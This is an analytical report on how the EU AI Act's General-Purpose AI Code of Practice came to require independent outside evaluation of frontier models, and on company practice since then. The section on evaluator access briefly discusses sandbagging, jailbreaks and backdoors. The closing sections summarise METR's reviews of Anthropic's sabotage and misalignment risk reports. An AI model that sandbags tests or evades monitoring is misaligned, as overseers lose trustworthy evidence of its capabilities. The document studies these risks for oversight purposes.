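Expert staff would not have exempted a provider from outside assessment. For example, even a provider with an excellent security team would have needed outsiders to assess the risk of cyberattacks if its new model was much better than existing ones at finding software vulnerabilities.

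If a provider could not find a qualified assessor after a good-faith effort, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report, the document about a model's risks that it would send to the AI Office. A provider that did find assessors could reject their recommendations if it recorded the disagreement.

The chairs explained that providers considered the evaluation ecosystem too young for strict mandates and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants had called for stricter, compulsory testing. The chairs emphasised that the Model Report was due only at release and that providers need not follow the assessors' advice. This answers most of the concern about pre-approval, since under this draft an assessor could embarrass a company but could not stop a release.

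### The third draft: all risks, unless the model is no riskier

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 11 March. Measure II.11.1 would require signatories to have models with systemic risk assessed by "independent external assessors" before release, "for all systemic risks identified". This commitment would start on 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's duties for providers began, to give companies time to find assessors.

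The chairs exempted two kinds of model. One is a "safely derived" model, which is a modified version, such as a compressed copy, of a model that has already gone through the Code's process. It must not score higher than the original on general capability tests, beyond a negligible margin of error.

The other exemption was for a model "similarly safe as or safer than" one already on the market. The new model could not score higher on tests of relevant capabilities and risks, handle additional types of input or output, or create new ways for a systemic risk to arise. The older model had to be free of known serious safety flaws, and the provider had to know enough about it to make the comparison. A cheaper version of last year's model might qualify, but a company's most capable model yet almost certainly would not.

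This exemption had two weaknesses. The provider's own qualified staff could run the comparison, so the provider would largely decide for itself whether it needed outside evaluators. The older model also did not need to have gone through the Code's process if it had been on the market before 2 May 2025, so a provider could avoid outside assessment by comparing its model with one that no outsider had assessed.

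In the third draft, the chairs dropped internal expertise as a consideration, so providers with enough of it had no exemption. This slightly narrowed the commitment, because under the second draft a provider without the necessary expertise would have needed outsiders even for a model that added no risk. But the third draft was stricter for new frontier models. The developer of the model that excelled at finding software vulnerabilities would now have needed outsiders to assess every systemic risk it had identified, including those on which the model was no worse than its predecessors.

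| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks outsiders assess before release | Not specified | Those that the model may increase, or that the provider cannot assess itself | All systemic risks the provider has identified |
| Which models are exempt | None named | Those that add no risk and that the provider is able to assess | Safely derived models and similarly safe or safer ones |
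| If the provider finds no assessor | Not covered | It relies on its own assessment and explains why | It treats the missing assessment as a source of extra risk and uncertainty |
| The AI Office | May test models | May assess models and recognise other assessors | May recognise assessors |
| After release | Independent testing "as appropriate" | "Non-restrictive" access for outside assessors | Access through a programming interface, including to versions without some safeguards |

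The fallback also became slightly stricter. A provider could search for assessors by publishing a call for at least two weeks. If it found nobody, it had to consider the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. But it could reject an assessor who would not agree to protect confidential information, even if that left it with none. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could perhaps have demanded confidentiality terms that few evaluators would accept.

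The chairs were less specific about independence in Measure II.11.1 than in the second draft, where they had asked for contractual guarantees of impartiality and policies on conflicts of interest. In the measure, they called the assessors "independent" but listed only expertise and information security as qualifications.

All the drafts gave external audits a much smaller role than external evaluations. The second draft listed a positive assessment by an external auditor as one possible indicator that a company's framework was adequate and that the company was following it, but companies could use their own staff instead. After providers complained about paperwork, the chairs removed all such indicators from the third draft, along with the separate check on whether companies followed their frameworks. Third-party auditors remained only as an option, "where available".

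### What Microsoft and Google asked for

Some of the companies' demands are public because Microsoft and Google lobbied German politicians as well as the chairs, and a German register publishes the papers that companies send to the federal government and parliament. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary, lists papers sent to the economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google sent papers to the finance ministry and to members of the Bundestag on 17 February.

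In its February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models and enough time, engineering support and computing power. It argued that this went far beyond current practice, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict conditions. Microsoft preferred a choice of approaches after release, including bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws.

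The chairs met part of this objection in the third draft by dropping the promise of unrestricted access. They clarified that access through a programming interface was enough and let companies apply stricter criteria to researchers who wanted more sensitive versions of a model. But they also gave outsiders a more definite right to useful access, specifying that researchers should be able to study models without some of their safeguards and that companies should give free credits for non-commercial research.

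In April, Microsoft went further in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asking the chairs to make outside assessment optional both before and after release. Microsoft said the chairs should only *encourage* outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available.

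These conditions resemble those of the second draft, but Microsoft joined them with "and" where the chairs had used "or". Under Microsoft's proposal, the Code would not even have encouraged a company with enough expert staff to bring in outside evaluators, however dangerous its model. Since the largest developers employ many of the leading experts, the clause would rarely have applied to them.

Microsoft repeated the industry's 2023 objections that evaluation methods were immature and assessors were scarce. The objection about scarcity was now weaker, because the third draft let a company release its model if it could not find an assessor. The doubts about methods deserve more weight, since a company that must pay for an outside test and explain its results has reason to worry that the test could be misleading.

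In its English paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google argued that compulsory third-party assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, might expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. In its German paper for the Bundestag, *AI Act Code of Practice*, Google objected to compulsory outside assessments "at every development step" (in translation). This poorly described the second draft, the latest version at the time. The chairs had limited pre-release assessments to particular risks, and providers could skip them for a model that added no risk if they had the expertise to assess it.

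The US government also opposed the draft, and its Mission to the EU sent a letter about it in April 2025. Copyright was probably more contested than outside evaluation. When Corporate Europe Observatory and the German lobbying watchdog LobbyControl investigated the drafting, one source told them that copyright drew far more resistance. Google's English paper fits this account, since it discusses copyright first and gives outside assessment only a few lines.

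### Did the third draft weaken outside assessment?

Groups that wanted strong rules disagreed about the chairs' changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the chairs had "considerably diluted" the safeguards as a whole since the first draft, but it welcomed the changes to outside assessment because they made it "harder for providers to self-exclude".

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, thought the chairs had weakened third-party evaluation. It objected that companies could claim exemptions based on internal expertise or on a similarly safe model, and called these exemptions unprecedented in other industries. It wanted third-party assessment to be the default for all general-purpose models.

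The Ada Lovelace Institute's reading is closer to the text. Measure II.11.1 contains no exemption for internal expertise, and even in the second draft expertise alone did not exempt a provider. WITNESS was right about the exemption for similarly safe models, and its complaint is fairer when compared against the first draft, which named no exemptions. "Unprecedented" is an overstatement, because EU law lets manufacturers assess most products themselves.

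Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, made a different criticism in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*. He wrote that the draft had "severely restricted" external audits, and that this favoured dominant companies, which could more easily carry out audits internally. The criticism is fair if it refers to audits in the strict sense, but the duty to obtain outside assessments before release had grown since December.

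Küsters was probably right about the advantage for large companies, but the exemption for similarly safe models explains it better than internal audits do. The chairs assumed that a provider knew enough about its own earlier models, and about fully open-source ones, to make the comparison. An established developer could compare a new model with its own previous one, but a newcomer would have to find an open-source model or persuade a rival to share information.

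Soder and Oueslati (2025) made the fullest argument for a stricter rule in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a statement for the think tank Interface. They called compulsory third-party assessment arguably the "most contentious" measure in the process. They wanted to exempt a provider only if it could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks, which would have removed the exemptions for similarly safe and safely derived models.

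Their main argument was that a company that tests itself writes its own exam and then grades it. This is a particular problem for general-purpose models because testers have so much freedom in choosing methods. They also argued that start-ups have too little leverage to demand safety evidence from large developers, so independent assessments would help start-ups build on these models with more confidence. Steady demand for assessments would bring new evaluation firms into the market, which could lower the cost for smaller developers. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that there are too few assessors, since few people will start such a firm without customers.

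Soder and Oueslati were less convincing on precedent. They wrote that EU law requires independent third parties whenever risks are "high, complex or uncertain", and asked why AI models should be exempt if syringes and boilers are not. Yet under the AI Act, providers assess most high-risk systems on their own. Soder and Oueslati also cited the yearly audits of large platforms, but by then the first of these audits had shown that some auditors would say little about systemic risks.

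The Ada Lovelace Institute and the chairs both expected outside assessment to affect few companies. The institute cited an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, that found about 25 models covered by the rules on systemic risk. It reported that the drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to be affected at any one time. Under Soder and Oueslati's stricter rule, assessors would also have had to examine modified versions of existing models.

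### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

Both companies argued that the chairs were going beyond the Act. Microsoft based its case on the wording of Recital 114, and Google complained about "ideas that were debated and rejected during the legislative process".

Martin Ebers, a law professor, argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that the Commission could not approve the third draft unchanged. In his view, a code may only clarify the Act's existing duties, and the draft created a new one by requiring independent assessors. The Act requires adversarial testing but does not require that independent assessors do it. He added that the Code would take effect only if the Commission approved it through an implementing act, which under EU case law may neither amend nor supplement the law it implements.

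Ebers is right that Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, but discusses only the article's rule on adversarial testing here. The article also imposes a broader duty to assess systemic risks. Article 56 leaves the details of that duty to a code of practice, which can plausibly cover who carries out the assessment.

The step about approval is weaker still, because the Act allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act but did not require this before providers could rely on it. Ebers also wrote that following an approved code would create a legal presumption of conformity, but the Act reserves that effect for official European standards. Without approval, companies were free to decline the Code, and a voluntary code can ask for more than the legal minimum.

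Recital 114 calls for internal or external testing "as appropriate", and the chairs said the conditions in their second draft followed their interpretation of these words. They thought the Code could spell out when outside testing was appropriate, while Microsoft thought the recital left the choice to each provider. Either reading is possible, because the recital does not specify who decides. The chairs' reading was easier to defend for the second draft, in which outsiders assessed particular risks, than for the third, in which outsiders assessed every identified risk of a new frontier model.

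The objection is stronger in practice than on paper. Ebers expected the Code to shape how the Commission enforced the Act, even against companies that did not sign it. If the Commission rejected a non-signatory's careful internal tests only because no outsider had taken part, it would impose a duty that the legislators had left out of the Act. The same problem would have arisen if the Commission had used its power to make the Code generally valid.

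Google's argument from the legislative history is only partly persuasive. Negotiators dropped compulsory outside red-teaming from the law in late 2023, but they did not rule it out for a code of practice.

Some of the Parliament's negotiators thought the third draft demanded too little. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members who had led work on the Act wrote to the Commission, alarmed that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. Their letter does not directly support outside assessors, but it does show that the people who had made the compromise disagreed about what would go against it.

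Ebers also criticised the process, saying that it had no structured rules, no input from the Parliament and no oversight by member states. According to the second draft, the chairs had met representatives of both, but these were consultations, and neither the Parliament nor the governments voted on the text.

The chairs kept the requirement for outside evaluation in the final Code of July 2025, along with the exemptions for similarly safe models and for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

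## When does the final Code require an outside evaluator?

A provider that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must have outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk. The provider can skip this only if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if the provider has looked for a qualified evaluator without success. The rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and the details are in several other measures. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

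### The default

Outside evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that Measure 1.2 requires before a model goes on the market. The provider lists the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and adds safeguards if it isn't. Appendix 1.4 puts four risks on every provider's list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing control of the model;
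- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must add any other systemic risks it identifies, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

Outside evaluators test the model in addition to the provider's own staff, and neither team can replace the other. Both teams must produce reproducible results and be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model.

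The provider must repeat the assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must also update the assessment of its most capable models every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour are unchanged or another exception applies. It can reuse any earlier work that is still relevant, so repeating the assessment does not always require new outside tests.

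### A similarly safe or safer model

To use the first exemption, the provider compares its new model with an older one, the "safe reference model". Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for the older model:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment. In the second case, the assessment must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
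- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The drafters assume this for a provider's own models. They also assume it for any other model on which the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more conditions, in Appendix 2.2:

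- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

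The provider must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the older model stops qualifying as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The exemption applies to each risk separately. A model that has improved only at hacking would need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but perhaps not for biological weapons.

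As in the third draft, a model released before the chapter may never have had an outside evaluation. This matters less as time passes, because a frontier model released in late 2026 would easily outscore anything on sale in July 2025. The loophole now mainly helps smaller and cheaper models.

The Code seems to prevent a provider from releasing a series of small upgrades, comparing each with the one before, and ending up with a much more dangerous model that no outsider has tested. A newer model can serve as the reference only if it has completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2.2 treats the steps that an exempt model skipped as unfinished parts of that assessment. On this reading, the provider must keep comparing its upgrades with the last model that completed the whole process. The drafters did not spell this out, so the AI Office could usefully clarify it in guidance.

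### A failed search

The second exemption covers a provider that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started searching early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The drafters' example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days, which matches the four weeks the think tank interface had recommended.

The public call is an example, so a provider that contacted evaluators privately might also comply. Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum fee and does not define "early". A provider could therefore make an offer that few evaluators would accept and still claim to have searched.

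A provider that uses this exemption must account for the extra uncertainty from having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. That could force it to add safeguards or postpone the release, but the provider decides how much the uncertainty counts.

How often providers use the exemption will depend partly on how many need evaluators. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They had written the rules for a small group of providers and urged the Commission to use its powers to keep that group small. If the Commission does not, more providers will compete for the same evaluators, and more will fail to find one.

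### Who counts as qualified and independent?

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. They also need suitable information security and, if they will see commercially confidential information, must agree to protect it.

The glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. Evaluators must also be free from the signatory's control when they reach conclusions, with contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The definition restores some of the detail lost in the third draft.

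The definition does not clearly bar an evaluator from accepting a fee from the provider. A firm with dozens of clients can probably take a provider's money without depending on it, but a small firm that earns half its income from one provider probably cannot. The drafters set no limit on the share of income that may come from one provider. The provider applies the definition and explains its choice of evaluator to the AI Office, but no authority has to approve the evaluator first. The Office later held a workshop on these questions, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, so it evidently saw a need to clarify them.

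### What the evaluator receives

Appendix 3.4 covers internal and external teams alike. The provider must give them:

- adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its internal activity, raw outputs and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions, training data and earlier test results;
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days as the example for most risks and methods;
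- enough computing power for long and repeated tests, and engineering help to fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is.

The provider may not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs to the model, or the model's outputs, without the evaluators' express permission. Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for support.

### What the AI Office learns

The provider reports on the evaluation in its Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, it explains whether and how the outside evaluators influenced its decision to go ahead. Under Measure 7.3, it supplies all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access and resources the outside evaluators had. It can arrange for the evaluators to send that description directly to the Office. A provider that relies on the exemption for similarly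 safe models must show how it met the conditions.

Measure 7.4 requires the provider to attach any available reports by the outside evaluators and to explain why it chose those evaluators. Existing confidentiality obligations take priority, so a strict contract could keep an evaluator's report from the Office. If no outside evaluator took part, the provider must justify this under one of the two exemptions. On a literal reading, a provider that found an evaluator for one risk but not for another would not have to justify the gap under this measure, because an outside evaluator did take part.

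Evaluators cannot block a release. Under Measure 4.2, the provider itself judges whether the risks are acceptable and may proceed only if it decides they are. The AI Office should have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but if the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, Measure 7.7 allows the full report to arrive up to 15 business days late. The interim version does not have to include the evaluators' reports, so customers could be using a model for three weeks before the Office reads them.

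### Access after release

Measure 3.5 also requires the provider to offer "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider chooses among applicants but must publish suitable selection criteria. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement too, again only for the risks on which they qualify as similarly safe.

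In one respect, these evaluators are better protected than those who test before release. The provider may not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. The provider also generally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent for testing before release, when the contract largely determines what evaluators may publish. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, welcomed the external evaluations but asked for more detailed guidance and robust legal protection for evaluators.

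### An invented example

Suppose a provider called Larkfield wants to release Lark 4, a slightly stronger version of Lark 3. Lark 3 went through the full assessment, Larkfield found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. Larkfield built both models, so it knows enough about Lark 3 to use it as the reference. It then compares the two models on the four listed risks.

| Risk | Lark 4 compared with Lark 3 | Outside evaluator needed? |
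|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Same scores, no new route to harm | No |
| Manipulation | Same scores, no new route to harm | No |
| Loss of control | Score up by one point | No, if Larkfield can show that the gain does not materially increase the risk |
| Cyberattacks | Finds 47 percent of the software flaws in a test, up from 38, and can combine several into one attack | Yes |

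Lark 4 fails two conditions on cyberattacks because it scores clearly higher and could cause harm in a new way. Larkfield keeps a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. If it finds one, the tests should take about 20 more. Larkfield therefore has to start at least eight weeks before release, and earlier if the contract takes time to negotiate.

If a security firm takes the job, Larkfield attaches the firm's report to the Model Report, explains why the firm was qualified and describes how the firm's findings affected the decision to release. For the other three risks, Larkfield sets out the comparison with Lark 3.

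Suppose instead that nobody qualified applies. Larkfield considers a score of 60 percent unacceptable and normally leaves a margin of 8 points, so any score below 52 would pass. Without an outside evaluation, it has to consider the added uncertainty. Widening the margin to 15 points would lower the limit to 45 percent, and Lark 4 would need more safeguards before it could go on sale. With a 10-point margin, the limit would be 50 percent and Lark 4 would pass. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so Larkfield could defend either choice, although the AI Office could challenge its reasons.

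### How access limits what an evaluator can find

If the security firm takes the job, its findings will depend heavily on how Larkfield interprets "adequate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access.

With *black-box* access, the firm can send prompts to Lark 4 and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Larkfield can also let the firm use a version that does not refuse harmful requests. The firm would probably notice if Lark 4 readily wrote working attack code. But the firm can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and the results depend on how skilfully it writes them. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

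*Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, including the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. These probabilities let the firm get a reliable estimate from fewer test runs. The firm can also use its own data to train the model further. If a little training on hacking exercises made Lark 4 much better at attacks, the firm would know that tests with ordinary prompts had underestimated the danger.

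*White-box* access lets the firm inspect and change the model's internal activity and train the model towards any goal. This could help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging can look just like inability to someone who sees only the answers. The evidence for white-box methods comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried them on closed models, according to Charnock and colleagues.

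The three levels roughly match the Code's glossary, which says that an "appropriate" measure may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues treat black-box access, including access to model versions without safeguards, as current best practice and therefore the minimum. They consider grey-box access the state of the art and within reach of frontier companies. This is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may disagree.

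Their minimum may be too low for many frontier models. In the chapter's first recital, signatories accept that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art. A provider whose model is much more capable than its predecessor would therefore struggle to defend black-box access alone. Its best argument would be security, because outsiders can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. Under Appendix 3.4, providers are to consider such risks, but also to take security measures against them. One option is structured access, which the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2023.

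Deeper access cannot fully make up for a lack of time. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluations have often been shorter than the Code's 20 business days. For example, Anthropic gave outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week or less.

### How this differs from an audit

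An evaluation under Appendix 3.5 measures how dangerous the model is, whereas an audit assesses compliance. The security firm might report that Lark 4 can combine software flaws into an attack, but its job would not include judging whether Larkfield had kept its commitments.

Measure 1.3 requires providers to review, at least once a year, whether their Safety and Security Framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but no outsider has to take part. This is an improvement on the third draft, from which the drafters had removed a similar check.

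Measure 8.1 comes closest to an audit of the company. The provider must arrange "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" that its risk management is adequate, and third-party auditors may supply it "if available". The assurance goes to the company's board or a similar body, not to the public. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that Measure 8.1 is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. A company with a strong internal audit team could plausibly argue that it does not need outside auditors.

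In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a fuller audit, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A company might protect its public chatbot well but store the weights carelessly, or use a riskier model internally. An Appendix 3.5 evaluation could miss both problems.

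In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) instead propose tying each finding to a specific service and its conditions of use, without extending it to a developer or model family in general. That makes sense for a tool that screens job applicants. For the systemic risks in the Code, the company-wide approach seems better, because stolen weights can cause harm regardless of how customers use the official product.

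Both groups object to letting companies set the terms of their own assessment. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees, but they suspect that frontier AI has too few companies for such a low limit. They also call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays from who evaluates, with an oversight body deciding which organisations qualify. Under the Code, the provider chooses the evaluator and will usually pay.

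An auditor also needs criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted set that is detailed enough. Under Measure 4.1, each provider defines its own levels of acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) adds that providers do not have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as separate decisions. Google's 2023 objection that the field lacked settled standards therefore still has some force against a pass-or-fail audit.

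Brundage and colleagues would have auditors rate the confidence their findings deserve on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level takes months, and auditors interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. The upper two levels involve continuous oversight, and the highest is meant to detect deliberate deception. Neither of these two levels was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

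An Appendix 3.5 evaluation with black-box access resembles the technical half of the paper's lowest audit level, which some other fields would not count as an audit. The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at this level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. A lowest-level audit would therefore cost well under 1 percent of the $100 million spent training GPT-4, so cost is a weak reason for a leading developer to refuse one. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand. Three other contributors, Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, helped draft the Code's safety chapter.

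Brundage and colleagues also want auditors and companies to publish at least a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, while boards and sometimes regulators receive the full report. Under Measure 10.2, by contrast, a provider publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. It need not publish one for a similarly safe model. In the summary, the provider must describe the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but it does not have to disclose whether outsiders evaluated the model or what they concluded.

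## What has happened since the rules began to apply?

Providers send their Model Reports to the AI Office but rarely have to publish them. The public record of the Code's first 16 months therefore consists of what companies chose to disclose, what evaluators were free to publish and a few statements by the Commission. Outside testing is common among the largest signatories, though it often takes less time than the Code suggests. The Commission has asked providers about outside testing but has not announced an evaluation of its own.

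### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft signed even though the final text kept the outside evaluations they had lobbied against. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so many smaller signatories probably don't need an outside evaluator.

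xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluation. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. In July 2025 the company called the Code's copyright provisions over-reach and said that other parts would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He did not single out external evaluation, although Microsoft and Google had made the same complaint about it a few months earlier. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had still not signed when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. All three companies remain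 subject to the Act if they place models on the EU market, but they have not promised to use outside evaluators.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' practices with the Code's rules on outside evaluation, using company documents and survey answers. It found nothing about outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while the other five companies disclosed some outside testing.

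| Company and model | Outside evaluators | Deepest access given to any of them | Longest time | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early versions of the model, before release | The UK institute got access on 22 September, a week before release | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
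| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, and US and UK government institutes | A version without refusal training or filters | Two to three weeks | OpenAI approves publications about pre-release tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Prompts and answers only, with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff write the reports internally |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | A version without refusal training or filters | More than five weeks | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
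| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy, for "general safety issues" | A version without refusal training or filters | Not stated | Evaluators may publish freely after release |

This comparison with the Code is not a finding on compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were on the market before the duties began in August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply. Z.ai has not signed the Code. Only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from signatories and were released after the duties began.

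OpenAI and Anthropic both gave evaluators less time than the Code's example of 20 business days. OpenAI's longest period was at most three weeks, and Anthropic's was about one week. A provider can still argue that a shorter period was adequate for a particular test. xAI and perhaps Google gave evaluators enough time, but neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders can't check whether they were qualified or independent.

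Independence could also be a problem for OpenAI. One of its nine evaluators was the AI red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Microsoft has an interest in the success of OpenAI's models, even though it does not depend heavily on OpenAI, so the AI Office might reasonably refuse to count its red team as independent.

The public record also doesn't show outside testing of every risk. Under the Code, outsiders evaluate every systemic risk by default, including the four that every provider must consider. The two evaluators listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested for deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour, which bears on loss of control. The Future of Life Institute lists no outsider who tested whether that model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's evaluators covered both of those risks and loss of control, but none clearly examined the manipulation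 of large populations.

Companies also differed in how they protected evaluators' confidentiality. Anthropic used settings that prevented the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers from being stored, and Google and xAI said they kept no logs. OpenAI offered the same protection only on request and where technically feasible, although the Code makes it the default.

OpenAI's outside tests finished after many of its staff had started using the model. This does not break the Code's rule on outside evaluation, which generally requires the assessment before a model goes on the market. But it means outsiders could not have warned OpenAI about a dangerous model before it was in wide use inside the company.

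### Has anyone used an exemption?

No signatory appears to have said publicly that it skipped outside evaluation because a model was similarly safe or because it could not find an evaluator. This is weak evidence that none has skipped it for these reasons, because the justification would be in a Model Report that the public probably cannot see.

A company that names no outside evaluator for a risk may have hired one without saying so, relied on an exemption, or ignored the commitment. The AI Office should be able to tell which of these happened for most models, but readers generally cannot tell from the *system card*, the document that developers usually publish with a new model.

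### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside work made public in 2026 was by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It went beyond model testing to review Anthropic's arguments about risk, including whether the company's safeguards would work.

This began as a pilot. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, it combined its own measurements of the model with nonpublic evidence from Anthropic.

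METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument, made in February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a longer argument about misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic would probably contain the harm if a known problem got worse. Much of the evidence concerns the company's operations, such as how it monitors the models its staff use and how it isolates models during training.

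On 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July had been low. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their doubt about the methods matters more than their agreement about the risk, because models will become more capable.

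Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Even so, examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

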